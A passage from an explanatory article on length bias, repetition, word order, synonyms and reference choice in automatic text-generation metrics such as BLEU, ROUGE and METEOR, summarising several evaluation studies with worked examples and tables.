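The correction reverses the order within each of these three pairs. Compressing the extracted sentences lowers F1 by almost five points, but after the correction the compressed summaries rank third of the 16 systems.

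This method may overcorrect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a system with short summaries can more easily beat random selection by a large margin. The result also depends on how the random baseline handles sentences. When the baseline chose whole sentences, the corrected scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with length, compared with 0.50 for plain F1. When it cut the last sentence to reach an exact length, the correlation was −0.12.

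A longer summary may also deserve a higher score because it tells the reader more. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of 60 news articles by six systems, and average informativeness correlated with average length at 0.96. In another test, the summaries were just the opening sentences of each article. When the limit rose from 50 to 110 words, informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale, while verbosity ratings showed no clear trend. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who rate informativeness also reward length, so agreement with their ratings doesn't prove that a metric is free of length bias.

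Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality in 14 metrics, using summaries of news, WikiHow instructions and Reddit posts from three neural models. They first estimated how much each score would rise if a summary moved up ten percentiles in length while the lengths of the article and reference stayed the same. Then they shuffled the summaries, so that each was scored against the reference for a different article, and repeated the calculation. Any remaining gain could not have come from summarizing the original article better.

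The table shows the average gain on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Metric | News | News, shuffled | WikiHow | WikiHow, shuffled | Reddit | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

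On news, shuffling removes nearly all of the gain from longer output for BLEU and ROUGE-2, but ROUGE-1 keeps almost two thirds of its gain and METEOR almost half. This is probably because a longer text contains more common words, which match single words in almost any reference, while longer sequences rarely match by chance. On news, a ten-percentile increase in length raises ROUGE-1 by more than the half-point gap that typically separates leading models on the same dataset.

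### Short answers score higher in question answering

In question answering, F1 favours short outputs instead. Reference answers are often a single name or number, so extra words in a correct answer lower precision without raising recall. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of L words has a ROUGE-L F1 of 2/(L + 1).

Researchers often count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5. With a one-word reference, a correct answer reaches 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and 0.5 only if it has at most three. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The model's 12-word answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813.", matches the reference but has an F1 of only 0.15.

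In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) examined how such errors affect research on uncertainty methods, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. To test a method, researchers often use ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong. They then calculate AUROC, the probability that the method assigns less uncertainty to a random correct answer than to a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

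Errors in the labels do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores. Let t be the proportion of "correct" labels that are right, and n the proportion of "incorrect" labels that are right. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (t + n − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If t and n are both 0.8, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.68, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.62, so the better method still ranks first.

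Answer length can distort tests that use ROUGE-L F1 to check whether a confidence method detects wrong answers. One common method measures confidence by the probability the model gave to its whole answer. This is the product of its tokens' probabilities, all below 1, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. ROUGE-L F1 also gives long answers lower scores. If the model gives a correct answer in a long sentence, the method reports high uncertainty and ROUGE labels the answer as wrong, so the test counts a correct answer as a detected error.

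Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four language models, varying only how they decided which answers were correct. This changed the ranking of the methods. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive when they judged correctness with ROUGE or similar metrics, but came last when they used a language model.

Four people rated each of 450 answers as a check on which labels to trust. Language-model judges agreed best with the raters. ROUGE-L recall came next, when an answer counted as correct only if it contained the entire reference. How well ROUGE-L F1 agreed with the raters varied greatly with the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets. All 450 answers came from the same one of the four models, so the human check is narrower than the main experiment.

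Recall doesn't penalize explanatory words, which is an advantage here. But as Santilli and colleagues point out, a model could inflate its score by listing several answers, one of which may be right.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports similar distortions with two language models and three datasets. No answer longer than 100 tokens reached the 0.3 threshold, however accurate it was. On questions from Google searches, a Mistral model's accuracy was 7.8% when measured with ROUGE and 39.0% when measured with a language-model judge. When the model was shown five examples of short answers, the gap narrowed, with scores of 20.9% and 35.8%.

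Across the three datasets, the length of Mistral's answers predicted its errors with an average AUROC of 0.91 under ROUGE labels, higher than any of the six uncertainty methods in the main comparison. Under the judge's labels, the average was 0.64. Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length predicts errors better than chance, but ROUGE labels greatly exaggerate how well it does so.

The paper also compared both kinds of label with human ratings of 200 answers, and the judge agreed with people far more often than ROUGE did. However, the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the result shows which one was usually right in those cases, but not how often ROUGE is wrong in general.

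### Controlling for length

The most direct solution is to compare outputs of the same length, as DUC did. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model judges that also used ROUGE and BLEU, kept only articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100 words. This reduced its two datasets from 2,000 articles each to 286 and 276, and the findings apply only to summaries of about that length. Asking for a length also doesn't guarantee it, since models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored instructions to be brief.

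Researchers testing summaries of several lengths may not need separate references for each length. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, found that references of a single length worked competitively for evaluating summaries of several lengths with ROUGE. This makes it practical to compare two systems at, say, 50, 100 and 200 words to see whether the same one scores higher each time.

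If the lengths can't be controlled, researchers can adjust the scores afterwards. One option is a penalty for departing from the reference length, but Sun and colleagues rejected this because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. Guo and Vosoughi instead used a statistical model to predict how a summary would have scored at the reference's length, and removed part of the difference. They tested this on 14 summarizers by comparing each metric's ranking with human ratings of coherence:

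| Metric | Kendall's τ, original | Divided by random selection | Adjusted by statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The adjustment greatly improved METEOR but made ROUGE-1 slightly worse. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because Guo and Vosoughi used the same human ratings to choose how much of the difference to remove. Coherence is also an odd target for a length correction, since a summary can be coherent and still leave out most of the article.

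Reporting the average output length along with precision and recall is much simpler. The truncated output has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.60, while the padded one has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which makes it obvious why the metrics disagree. Which output is better still depends on whether the reader would rather miss something or read something unnecessary.

Checking a metric against human judgments often can't reveal a length bias, because the systems being scored write outputs of similar length. Chiang and colleagues developed a metric that subtracted points for surplus words, and its average correlation with human judgments was 0.72 on translations from a 2007 evaluation. When they changed the formula to reward surplus words without limit, the correlation rose to 0.79. They attributed the increase to the small number of systems, and suggested that future test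 sets include some deliberately bad systems with very short or very long translations.

### Length bias in newer metrics

Metrics that use neural networks to compare meanings also respond to length, sometimes in the opposite direction. When Guo and Vosoughi shuffled the summaries, BERTScore, which matches words by their neural representations, fell on all three datasets as summaries got longer. ROUGE and METEOR scores rose.

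*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics that judge a translation without a reference. The study used professional translations from English into ten languages, assumed to be error-free, and extended each passage from one segment to five. All six metrics gave the longer passages lower scores in every language. Scores fell by 4 to 8 points out of 100 for MetricX-24, a metric trained on human ratings, and by up to 13.5 points for a language-model judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that these drops are too large to be explained by the greater chance of a real flaw in a longer passage. They traced the problem in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors, and largely corrected it by normalizing for length during training.

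A second experiment used 1,759 pairs of translations, each pair made from the same source text. Two professional annotators had judged the translations in each pair equally good, but one was longer. A metric with no length bias would score the shorter one higher half the time. For translations from English, MetricX-24 did so 56% of the time, two small language-model judges about 50%, and a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash 41%.

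In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) likewise found that language-model judges prefer longer responses, and attributed this to longer responses containing more information. They address this by comparing each response with one of similar length.

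## How each score treats repetition and word order

A text can have the right length and the right words but still read badly because it repeats itself or puts words in the wrong order. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR have no separate penalty for repetition. Most of them penalize changes in word order, but the size of the penalty depends little on whether the new order changes the meaning.

### Repetition

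Suppose a system writes the committee sentence twice in a row. Clipping in BLEU and ROUGE, and one-to-one alignment in METEOR, let each word of the reference match only once, so the second copy matches nothing. The scores are therefore the same as for the padded output, whose ten extra words match nothing either:

| Added to the committee sentence | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR (2005) |
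|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence again | 0.456 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.909 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.456 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.909 |
| "debate" again at the end | 0.893 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| An unrelated word at the end | 0.893 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| "approved" again, straight after itself | 0.794 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.986 |
| An unrelated word after "approved" | 0.702 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.986 |

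A surplus copy of an n-gram earns no credit, but it brings no further penalty either. It doesn't lower ROUGE recall at all. The word limits in the DUC evaluations partly made up for this, since a system that repeated itself had less room for other content.

BLEU penalizes a repeated word in the middle of a sentence less than an unrelated word in the same place. "Committee approved approved the" still contains the bigrams "committee approved" and "approved the", but replacing the second "approved" with an unrelated word would break up "approved the". *RoMe* (2022), which introduced a metric with a separate score for grammar, gives a sentence with a repeated word as a case that BLEU cannot handle. The repeated word does normally lower the BLEU score, but by no more than any other surplus word would.

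Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, tested this on machine translations into English, each with one deliberate error, such as "duty free free" for "duty free". They counted a metric as correct if it scored the original translation higher than the damaged one. With about 1,000 sentences for each error, the results were:

| Error | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word appears twice | 93.2% | 85.4% | 99.7% |
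| Last word appears four times | 95.7% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra word that changes the meaning | 93.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

BLEU fell about as often for a harmless repetition as for an added word that changed the meaning. Some of its failures probably come from the brevity penalty, because an extra word can raise the score of a translation that is too short. The ROUGE-2 figures must be for F1, since added words can't lower recall.

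These percentages measure how often a score fell, not by how much. METEOR's average drop was not statistically significant, even when the last word appeared four times (p = 0.10). However, Karpinska and colleagues tested the original and damaged translations as unrelated samples, and such a test can miss a small drop that occurs in most sentences.

### Common words in long texts

Clipping strictly limits credit for repeated words only when the reference is short. The committee sentence contains "the" twice, so a candidate gets credit for at most two uses. If a 300-word reference summary contains "the" 18 times, ROUGE-1 credits up to 18, wherever they occur in the candidate. METEOR's alignment has the same limit, although scattered matches increase its fragmentation penalty. The problem is smaller for BLEU in translation, where clipping applies to each sentence separately. But BLEU uses the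 highest count in any single reference, so adding references can raise the limit but never lower it.

Repeating a sentence can raise ROUGE-1 F1. Suppose a 50-word summary shares 20 words with a 50-word reference, for an F1 of 40/100, or 0.40. The system then repeats one of its ten-word sentences. If three common words in the copy match occurrences in the reference that were not yet counted, F1 rises to 46/110, or 0.42. ROUGE-2 is less vulnerable because few of the repeated bigrams will occur a second time in the reference.

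Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared how metrics and people score this kind of damage. They applied 34 types of change to correct texts from six tasks, and asked 15 computer science graduates to rate from 0 to 10 how much each type altered a text. They then compared these ratings with the drop in scores from each of 25 metrics. For summaries, most metrics' scores hardly fell when phrases or sentences were repeated.

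One of their examples, for programs that turn data into text, changes "Beethoven was a German musician" to "Beethoven was a German musician and German musician". With the original as the reference, the repetitive version scores 0.94 on the 2005 METEOR formula, because recall is perfect and has most of the weight, and 0.52 on BLEU. The graduates rated changes to the "meaning/essence" of a text, which repetition usually leaves intact, so their ratings may understate how much repetition bothers readers.

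To measure repetition directly, researchers compare a text with itself instead of a reference. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) uses Seq-Rep-3, the share of a text's trigrams that are repeats. If only the second occurrence counts as a repeat, the doubled committee sentence scores 8/18, or 0.44, and the padded output scores zero. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR give those two texts identical scores. One of the measures in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) is Self-BLEU, which compares each segment of a text with the others, so a high score indicates repetition.

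### Word order within a sentence

The reordered committee output moves "on friday after debate" to the front without changing the meaning or grammar. For comparison, the scrambled output below swaps the two words in each successive pair of the reference, giving "committee the the approved budget new friday on debate after".

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
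| Reordered | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.889 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-1 ignores order completely. The other scores differ because each depends on a different feature of the new order:

- **BLEU and ROUGE-2** lose the n-grams that cross a new join. The reordered output has one join, between "debate" and "the", which costs one bigram, two trigrams and three 4-grams. A single join does less damage in a longer text. In a 25-word sentence, BLEU would be 0.93.
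- **ROUGE-L** can count only the longer of the two blocks that changed places.
- **METEOR** deducts almost nothing for the reordered output's two chunks, while every word of the scrambled output is its own chunk, which brings the maximum penalty.

ROUGE-L therefore penalizes the harmless move most. Its score drops according to how many words move, regardless of how the result reads. Swapping two halves of equal length would give a good sentence 0.50, the same as the scrambled one. With its current English parameters, METEOR gives the two outputs about 0.57 and 0.40 if all words have equal weight. Its 2005 parameters separate them much better.

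BLEU also doesn't separate word order from word choice. The paraphrase of the committee sentence has every word or its equivalent in the original position, but its BLEU score is 0.41, far below the reordered output's 0.786. *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) criticizes n-grams as a limited test of order because they count only exact matches. It also describes a use of BLEU that avoids the problem. To measure how much word order differs between two languages, Al-Onaizan and Papineni rearranged a sentence to follow the other language's order and scored it against the original. Both versions have the same words, so any drop in the score must come from word order.

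### When order changes the meaning

Lin's reference "police killed the gunman" shows what happens when a change of order reverses the meaning. "The gunman killed police" contains the same four words but makes the gunman the killer. "The gunman was killed by police" reports the event correctly. The false sentence scores higher on all of these measures:

| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR (2005) | BLEU, words and bigrams only |
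|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| the gunman was killed by police | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Both sentences have the shared words in the same order, so they receive the same penalty for order. METEOR counts three chunks in each and applies a penalty of 21%. The true sentence loses more overall because "was" and "by" match nothing. Standard BLEU, which uses n-grams of up to four words, is zero for both unless the program uses smoothing.

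The false gunman sentence scores 0.50 on ROUGE-L, only slightly below the 0.60 for the harmless reordering of the committee sentence. The METEOR gap is larger, 0.79 against 0.996, but mainly because the gunman sentence is short and its chunks are small. None of the formulas represents who did what to whom, so none can distinguish a harmless change of order from a harmful one.

*RoMe* tests metrics on sentences in the passive. Spearman's correlation with human ratings was at most 0.04 for BLEU and 0.10 for METEOR, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for the paper's own metric. This is weak evidence of a specific problem with word order, because both metrics did almost as badly on sentences where words were replaced but the order was unchanged.

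### The permutation argument

BLEU can also give a high score to text with its words in an unreadable order if short pieces of it match the reference. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) calculated how many such orders exist. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* lists this calculation among the earliest tests of a metric's robustness.

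A candidate can be cut wherever two neighbouring words form a bigram that doesn't match any reference, and the pieces can be rearranged without lowering the BLEU score. No existing match is lost, because an n-gram that crossed a cut would contain the unmatched bigram. The length and the brevity penalty also stay the same. The score may rise if two rearranged pieces form a new match.

A candidate of k words has k − 1 bigrams. If b of them match, there are k − 1 − b cuts and k − b pieces, which gives:

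possible orders = (k − b)!

The paper's example is a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami. It has 18 words and punctuation marks, which form 17 bigrams, and 10 of these match. Cutting the translation at the seven that don't match leaves eight pieces, including "Appeared calm", "he was" and "to the American plane". These can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken". The paper's match counts give the original translation a BLEU score of 0.42, and every rearrangement scores at least as high.

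Callison-Burch and colleagues did the same calculation for every sentence from one of the best systems in a 2005 evaluation. Some sentences had more than 10⁷³ possible orders. A sentence needs at least 55 pieces to reach that number, so the largest counts come from very long sentences.

They acknowledge that this freedom shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. The reordered committee output has ten words and eight matching bigrams, which leaves 2! = 2 possible orders, its own and the reference's. If all nine bigrams match, only one order remains.

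Ordinary translations often differ greatly from the reference, especially when only one is available. In the English-German example in sacreBLEU's documentation, 26.6% of the system's bigrams matched the reference. At that rate, a 25-word sentence would have about six matching bigrams. Splitting it wherever a bigram doesn't match would leave about 19 pieces, which could be arranged in about 10¹⁷ orders without breaking up a matching bigram.

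The calculation shows that a readable translation and a nonsensical one can have the same BLEU score, so equal scores are not evidence of equal quality. The paper calls this a theoretical point. Real translation programs don't shuffle their phrases at random, and the calculation doesn't show how likely a system is to write any of these sentences.

METEOR may have similar weaknesses, according to the paper, and its formula does allow the same kind of rearrangement. The penalty depends on the number of chunks but not on their order. If the program chooses the alignment with the fewest chunks, as newer versions do, rearranging whole chunks can't lower the score. ROUGE-2 allows the same (k − b)! orders as BLEU, and ROUGE-1 allows any order. ROUGE-L does fall when intact pieces change places, so it penalizes this kind of nonsense more but also deducts heavily for the harmless move in the committee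 sentence.

### Tests with scrambled text

Complete shuffles are easy to detect. Karpinska and colleagues included three drastic changes in their tests: shuffling all the words, substituting an unrelated translation, and replacing the text with a full stop. BLEU and METEOR scored the original higher than the altered version every time, and ROUGE-2 did so 99.9% of the time.

Accuracy was much lower on minor errors, at 72.5% for BLEU, 59.0% for METEOR and 47.1% for ROUGE-2. The minor errors included swaps of two neighbouring words and changes to spelling, punctuation and capital letters. Software that ignores capitals gives the same score before and after a change to them, and the test counts ties as failures. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how each metric treats word order.

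*Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) made small changes to one caption. Adding redundant words had little effect on the scores, while changing the word order notably lowered BLEU and ROUGE. That agrees with the formulas, but one caption can't show how large the effects usually are.

Some neural metrics also respond strongly to word order. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) shuffled words within groups of four in translations into Indian languages. This lowered scores from the neural metric COMET more than any other change it tested on translations. The same shuffle would leave ROUGE-1 scores unchanged.

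The order of sentences has much less effect on n-gram scores than the order of words. Take a summary of three 20-word sentences that is identical to its reference, and reverse the order of the sentences:

| Score | After reversing the sentences |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L, sentence by sentence | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L, whole text as one sequence | 0.33 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.9999 |

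If a candidate text contains the reference's three sentences in reverse order, BLEU and ROUGE-2 fall very little because only the word sequences that span the two joins between sentences change. Lin's sentence-by-sentence ROUGE-L ignores sentence order, while the version that treats the text as one sequence can count only one of the three sentences.

These calculations agree with Sai and colleagues' finding that most of the metrics they tested on summaries hardly responded to reordered sentences. *HoWToBench* (2026) tested longer texts. It took 50 pieces written by language models and repeated up to three paragraphs at different positions, deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences, or changed the genre. It found that BLEU, the neural metric BLEURT and one of the two language-model judges it tested were vulnerable to these changes. The other judge, the paper's own method, gave lower scores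 after every type of change.

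## Synonyms, false statements and the choice of references

Different wording lowers the scores far more than a different order of sentences, even when the meaning stays the same. All three metrics score the false statement about the committee higher than the true paraphrase:

| Score | Paraphrase | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.411 | 0.707 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| METEOR (2005), identical words only | 0.589 | 0.895 |

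The false statement changes one word and the paraphrase changes four. Without a synonym list, the formulas do not use the meanings of the new words, so changing only "approved" to "passed", which means the same thing here, would give exactly the same three scores as changing it to "rejected".

### What synonym lists can repair

If METEOR matched all four replaced words as synonyms, the paraphrase would score almost 1. If it matches the other three but not "following" with "after", the paraphrase has nine matches in two chunks, just like the false statement, and both score 0.895.

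WordNet can't supply that fourth pair, because it covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not prepositions. It also leaves out pairs that are related without being synonyms. Banerjee and Lavie suggested giving these partial credit in a later version of METEOR, such as 0.3 for "computer" and "workstation". The paraphrase tables added to METEOR in 2010 fill some of the gaps.

METEOR ignores context, so it also matches words that are synonyms only in other contexts. WordNet groups "pass" with "die" because "pass" can mean "die" when said of a person. Every word of "the bill died on friday" would therefore match "the bill passed on friday", and the synonym stage would raise the sentence's score even though it reports the opposite result.

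Most languages have fewer of these resources. In METEOR 1.3, Denkowski and Lavie provided synonyms only for English and stemming only for English, French, German and Spanish. Czech had neither, and its paraphrase table was about an eighth the size of the English one. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025) also says that METEOR's dependence on handcrafted resources limits its use across languages.

### Common words count as much as names

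BLEU and ROUGE-1 give the same credit for matching an article, a name, a number or the word "not". The table shows the effect of changing one word of the committee sentence. The last column uses METEOR's current English settings, assuming that "the", "a" and "on" are the only function words and that only identical words match.

| Change | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | METEOR (2005) | METEOR (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
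| "the new budget" becomes "a new budget" | 0.658 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.53 |
| "approved" becomes "rejected" | 0.707 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.49 |
| "friday" becomes "monday" | 0.707 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.49 |
| "debate" becomes "dinner" | 0.880 | 0.90 | 0.899 | 0.54 |

BLEU drops most for the harmless change of article. The second "the" belongs to four of the sentence's 4-grams, while "approved" and "friday" belong to three each and the final word belongs to only one. The penalty for a wrong word therefore depends on its position, regardless of its importance.

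METEOR's content-word weights correct some of this. Denkowski and Lavie introduced them for cases where one translation gets only the main verb wrong and another gets only a determiner, such as "the", wrong. When they tuned the weights to human rankings, content words received higher weights than function words in all five languages, though only slightly higher in German. With these weights, changing the article lowers the score less than reversing the vote.

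The weights solve only part of the problem. "Dinner" still scores slightly higher than the harmless "a", because an error at the end of the sentence leaves the matched words in one chunk. All content words also have the same weight, whether they identify the day of the vote or describe the debate. METEOR identifies function words by frequency alone, so "not" is almost certainly one of them. It would then have a third of the weight of an ordinary noun, although leaving it out can reverse a sentence's meaning.

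NIST developed a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight. On the seven Chinese-English systems in Banerjee and Lavie's test, the variant's correlation with human ratings was 0.892, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. With so few systems, the difference is only weak evidence that the weighting helps.

### Rich word forms and text without spaces

Exact matching treats different forms of a word as different words. The Shona word "vakaenda" ("they went") has separate parts for the plural subject, the distant past and the verb. An output with the wrong tense would get no credit for the word, even though the subject and verb are right. In English, "they go" would still match the "they" in "they went".

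Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may treat a whole sentence as one token. Some ROUGE packages also delete every character outside the Latin alphabet, which leaves almost nothing of a Chinese or Arabic summary to compare. One workaround is to convert each Chinese word or character to a number before running ROUGE.

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, tested how much this matters for summaries in eight languages. They generated summaries of about 400 news articles per language with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, deliberately damaged a third of them, and had people rate the results. The table shows Pearson's r with ratings of completeness, meaning how well a summary covers the main ideas:

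| Metric | Chinese, Yoruba | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| ROUGE-1 on word fragments | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| BLEU on dictionary forms | – | – | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| chrF | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.38 |

Arabic and Hebrew pack several grammatical meanings into each word. Reducing their words to dictionary forms raised BLEU's correlation from −0.10 to 0.40, by far the largest improvement in the table. No single way of dividing text worked best in every language. Splitting words into fragments also raised ROUGE-1's correlation in Arabic and Hebrew, but slightly lowered it in Chinese, Yoruba, Japanese and Turkish.

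Missed matches explain weak correlations better than negative ones, because random undercounting would push a correlation towards zero but not below it. Part of the negative correlation may come from combining the Arabic and Hebrew summaries, which had average completeness ratings of 2.7 and 3.5. If the Hebrew summaries also had lower overlap scores, the combined correlation could be negative even if neither language had a negative correlation by itself. However, Mondshine and colleagues cite an earlier study that found negative correlations for ROUGE in Hebrew alone.

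chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, so related word forms and spelling variants earn partial credit. Rimal and Rimal (2026), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, chose a version of it for Nepali written in Latin letters, where the same word may appear as "khana" or "khaana". Exact word matching gives this pair no credit, though every two-letter sequence in the first spelling also occurs in the second. But shared letters don't guarantee shared meaning, since "disapproved" contains the whole of "approved", and chrF had the lowest correlation of all in Arabic and Hebrew.

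### Scoring against several references

Additional references can make up for some missing synonyms. Suppose a second person writes the reference "the panel passed the spending plan on friday following discussion". BLEU pools the n-grams from both references, while METEOR scores the output against each reference and keeps the better score. ROUGE also takes the best match, but Lin's package adds jackknifing, which averages the two scores when there are two references.

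| Score | Paraphrase, one reference | Paraphrase, two | False statement, one | False statement, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.411 | 0.841 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| ROUGE-1, best match | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-1, jackknifed | – | 0.70 | – | 0.65 |
| METEOR (2005), identical words only | 0.589 | 0.794 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

BLEU now ranks the paraphrase first, because "the panel passed the" matches one reference and "the new budget on" matches the other. METEOR and best-match ROUGE can't combine matches from both references, so they still rank the false statement first. Jackknifing reverses the ROUGE ranking because the false statement closely resembles only one of the references.

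Pooling also allows an output to combine pieces of different references into a sentence that no translator would write, and only the longer n-grams will fail to match. Banerjee and Lavie called their method a weak use of several references, but they needed to compare the output with one reference at a time to measure recall.

More references also raise BLEU without any change in the output. In the original study by Papineni and colleagues, the same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

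Papineni and colleagues also tested whether one reference per sentence was enough. For each of the 40 news stories, they picked one of the four translators at random and used only that person's version. The five systems kept the same order, though they were easy to rank. Papineni and colleagues concluded that a large test set could use single references, as long as these didn't all come from the same translator.

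*References Matter* (2025) used a harder test, with 100 news articles and 11 human summaries of each. It ranked 20 summarizers against randomly chosen references, repeated this 100 times, and measured how well the rankings agreed. With one reference per article, agreement was very weak to moderate for BLEU and ROUGE, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed five to ten per article to become as consistent as BERTScore was with one. Averaging ROUGE over the references gave steadier rankings than taking the best match.

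METEOR's rankings changed much less with the choice of reference than those of BLEU and ROUGE, even when only one reference was used, but this doesn't make them more accurate. A metric that rewarded only length would rank summaries the same way whatever the reference, and METEOR somewhat favors longer summaries because it emphasizes recall.

The human summaries differ widely. When *References Matter* scored each one against the others for the same article, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. A good summary can therefore get a low ROUGE score.

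### Literal references favour literal translations

Human translators often follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which leaves traces of its word order and vocabulary in the translation. Linguists call this style translationese. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) investigates whether translationese in the references gives literal machine translations an advantage.

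"BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent" (Freitag et al., 2020) evaluates the 22 English-German systems from WMT 2019 using references that linguists paraphrased as much as possible without changing the meaning. One headline says that a church's bells have fallen silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The official German reference keeps that order, while one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems and makes them the cause of the silence.

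With the paraphrased references, BLEU scores fell sharply but agreed better with human judgments. Facebook's system, which people ranked first, dropped from 43.6 to 15.1. Among the seven systems that people rated best, its BLEU score ranked sixth on the official references and first on the paraphrased ones. For all 22 systems, Kendall's τ rose from 0.72 to 0.79. If there were no ties, BLEU put about 24 of the 231 pairs of systems in the wrong order, down from about 32. METEOR's τ also rose, from 0.74 to 0.81, so the problem wasn't specific to BLEU.

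A second experiment used three systems that differed in how natural their German was. One learned only from existing translations. Another added a program that rewrote its output in more natural German. The third also learned from ordinary German text paired with machine translations into English, a technique called back-translation.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, official references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
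|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Output rewritten | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the official references, the system that people liked least has the highest BLEU score. With the paraphrased references, the BLEU scores rank all three systems correctly, but each is only 0.2 points from the next. The first result is the stronger evidence, since a researcher relying on the official references would have rejected an improvement because of a gap of almost five points.

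The matching 4-grams help explain the difference. For Facebook's system, the most frequent match with the official references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. With the paraphrased references, the top matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", at three each. Paraphrasing a sentence removes many stock phrases but usually keeps names and numbers, so paraphrased references partly correct for BLEU's equal weighting of words.

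Adding references didn't have the same effect. Freitag and colleagues commissioned a second ordinary translation, but using it together with the official one gave a τ of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 for the new translation alone. Pooling both translations with their paraphrases also gave 0.75. Most n-grams that matched a paraphrase already matched an ordinary reference, so the paraphrases hardly changed the pooled counts.

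The most accurate references didn't give the best rankings either. Human raters gave the paraphrases an average of 81.8 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 85.3 for the official references. Freitag and colleagues suspect these scores somewhat overstate the gap, because a literal translation is easier to check against its source. These experiments all involved translation from English into German, so the size of the effect may differ for other languages.

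### When systems write better than the references

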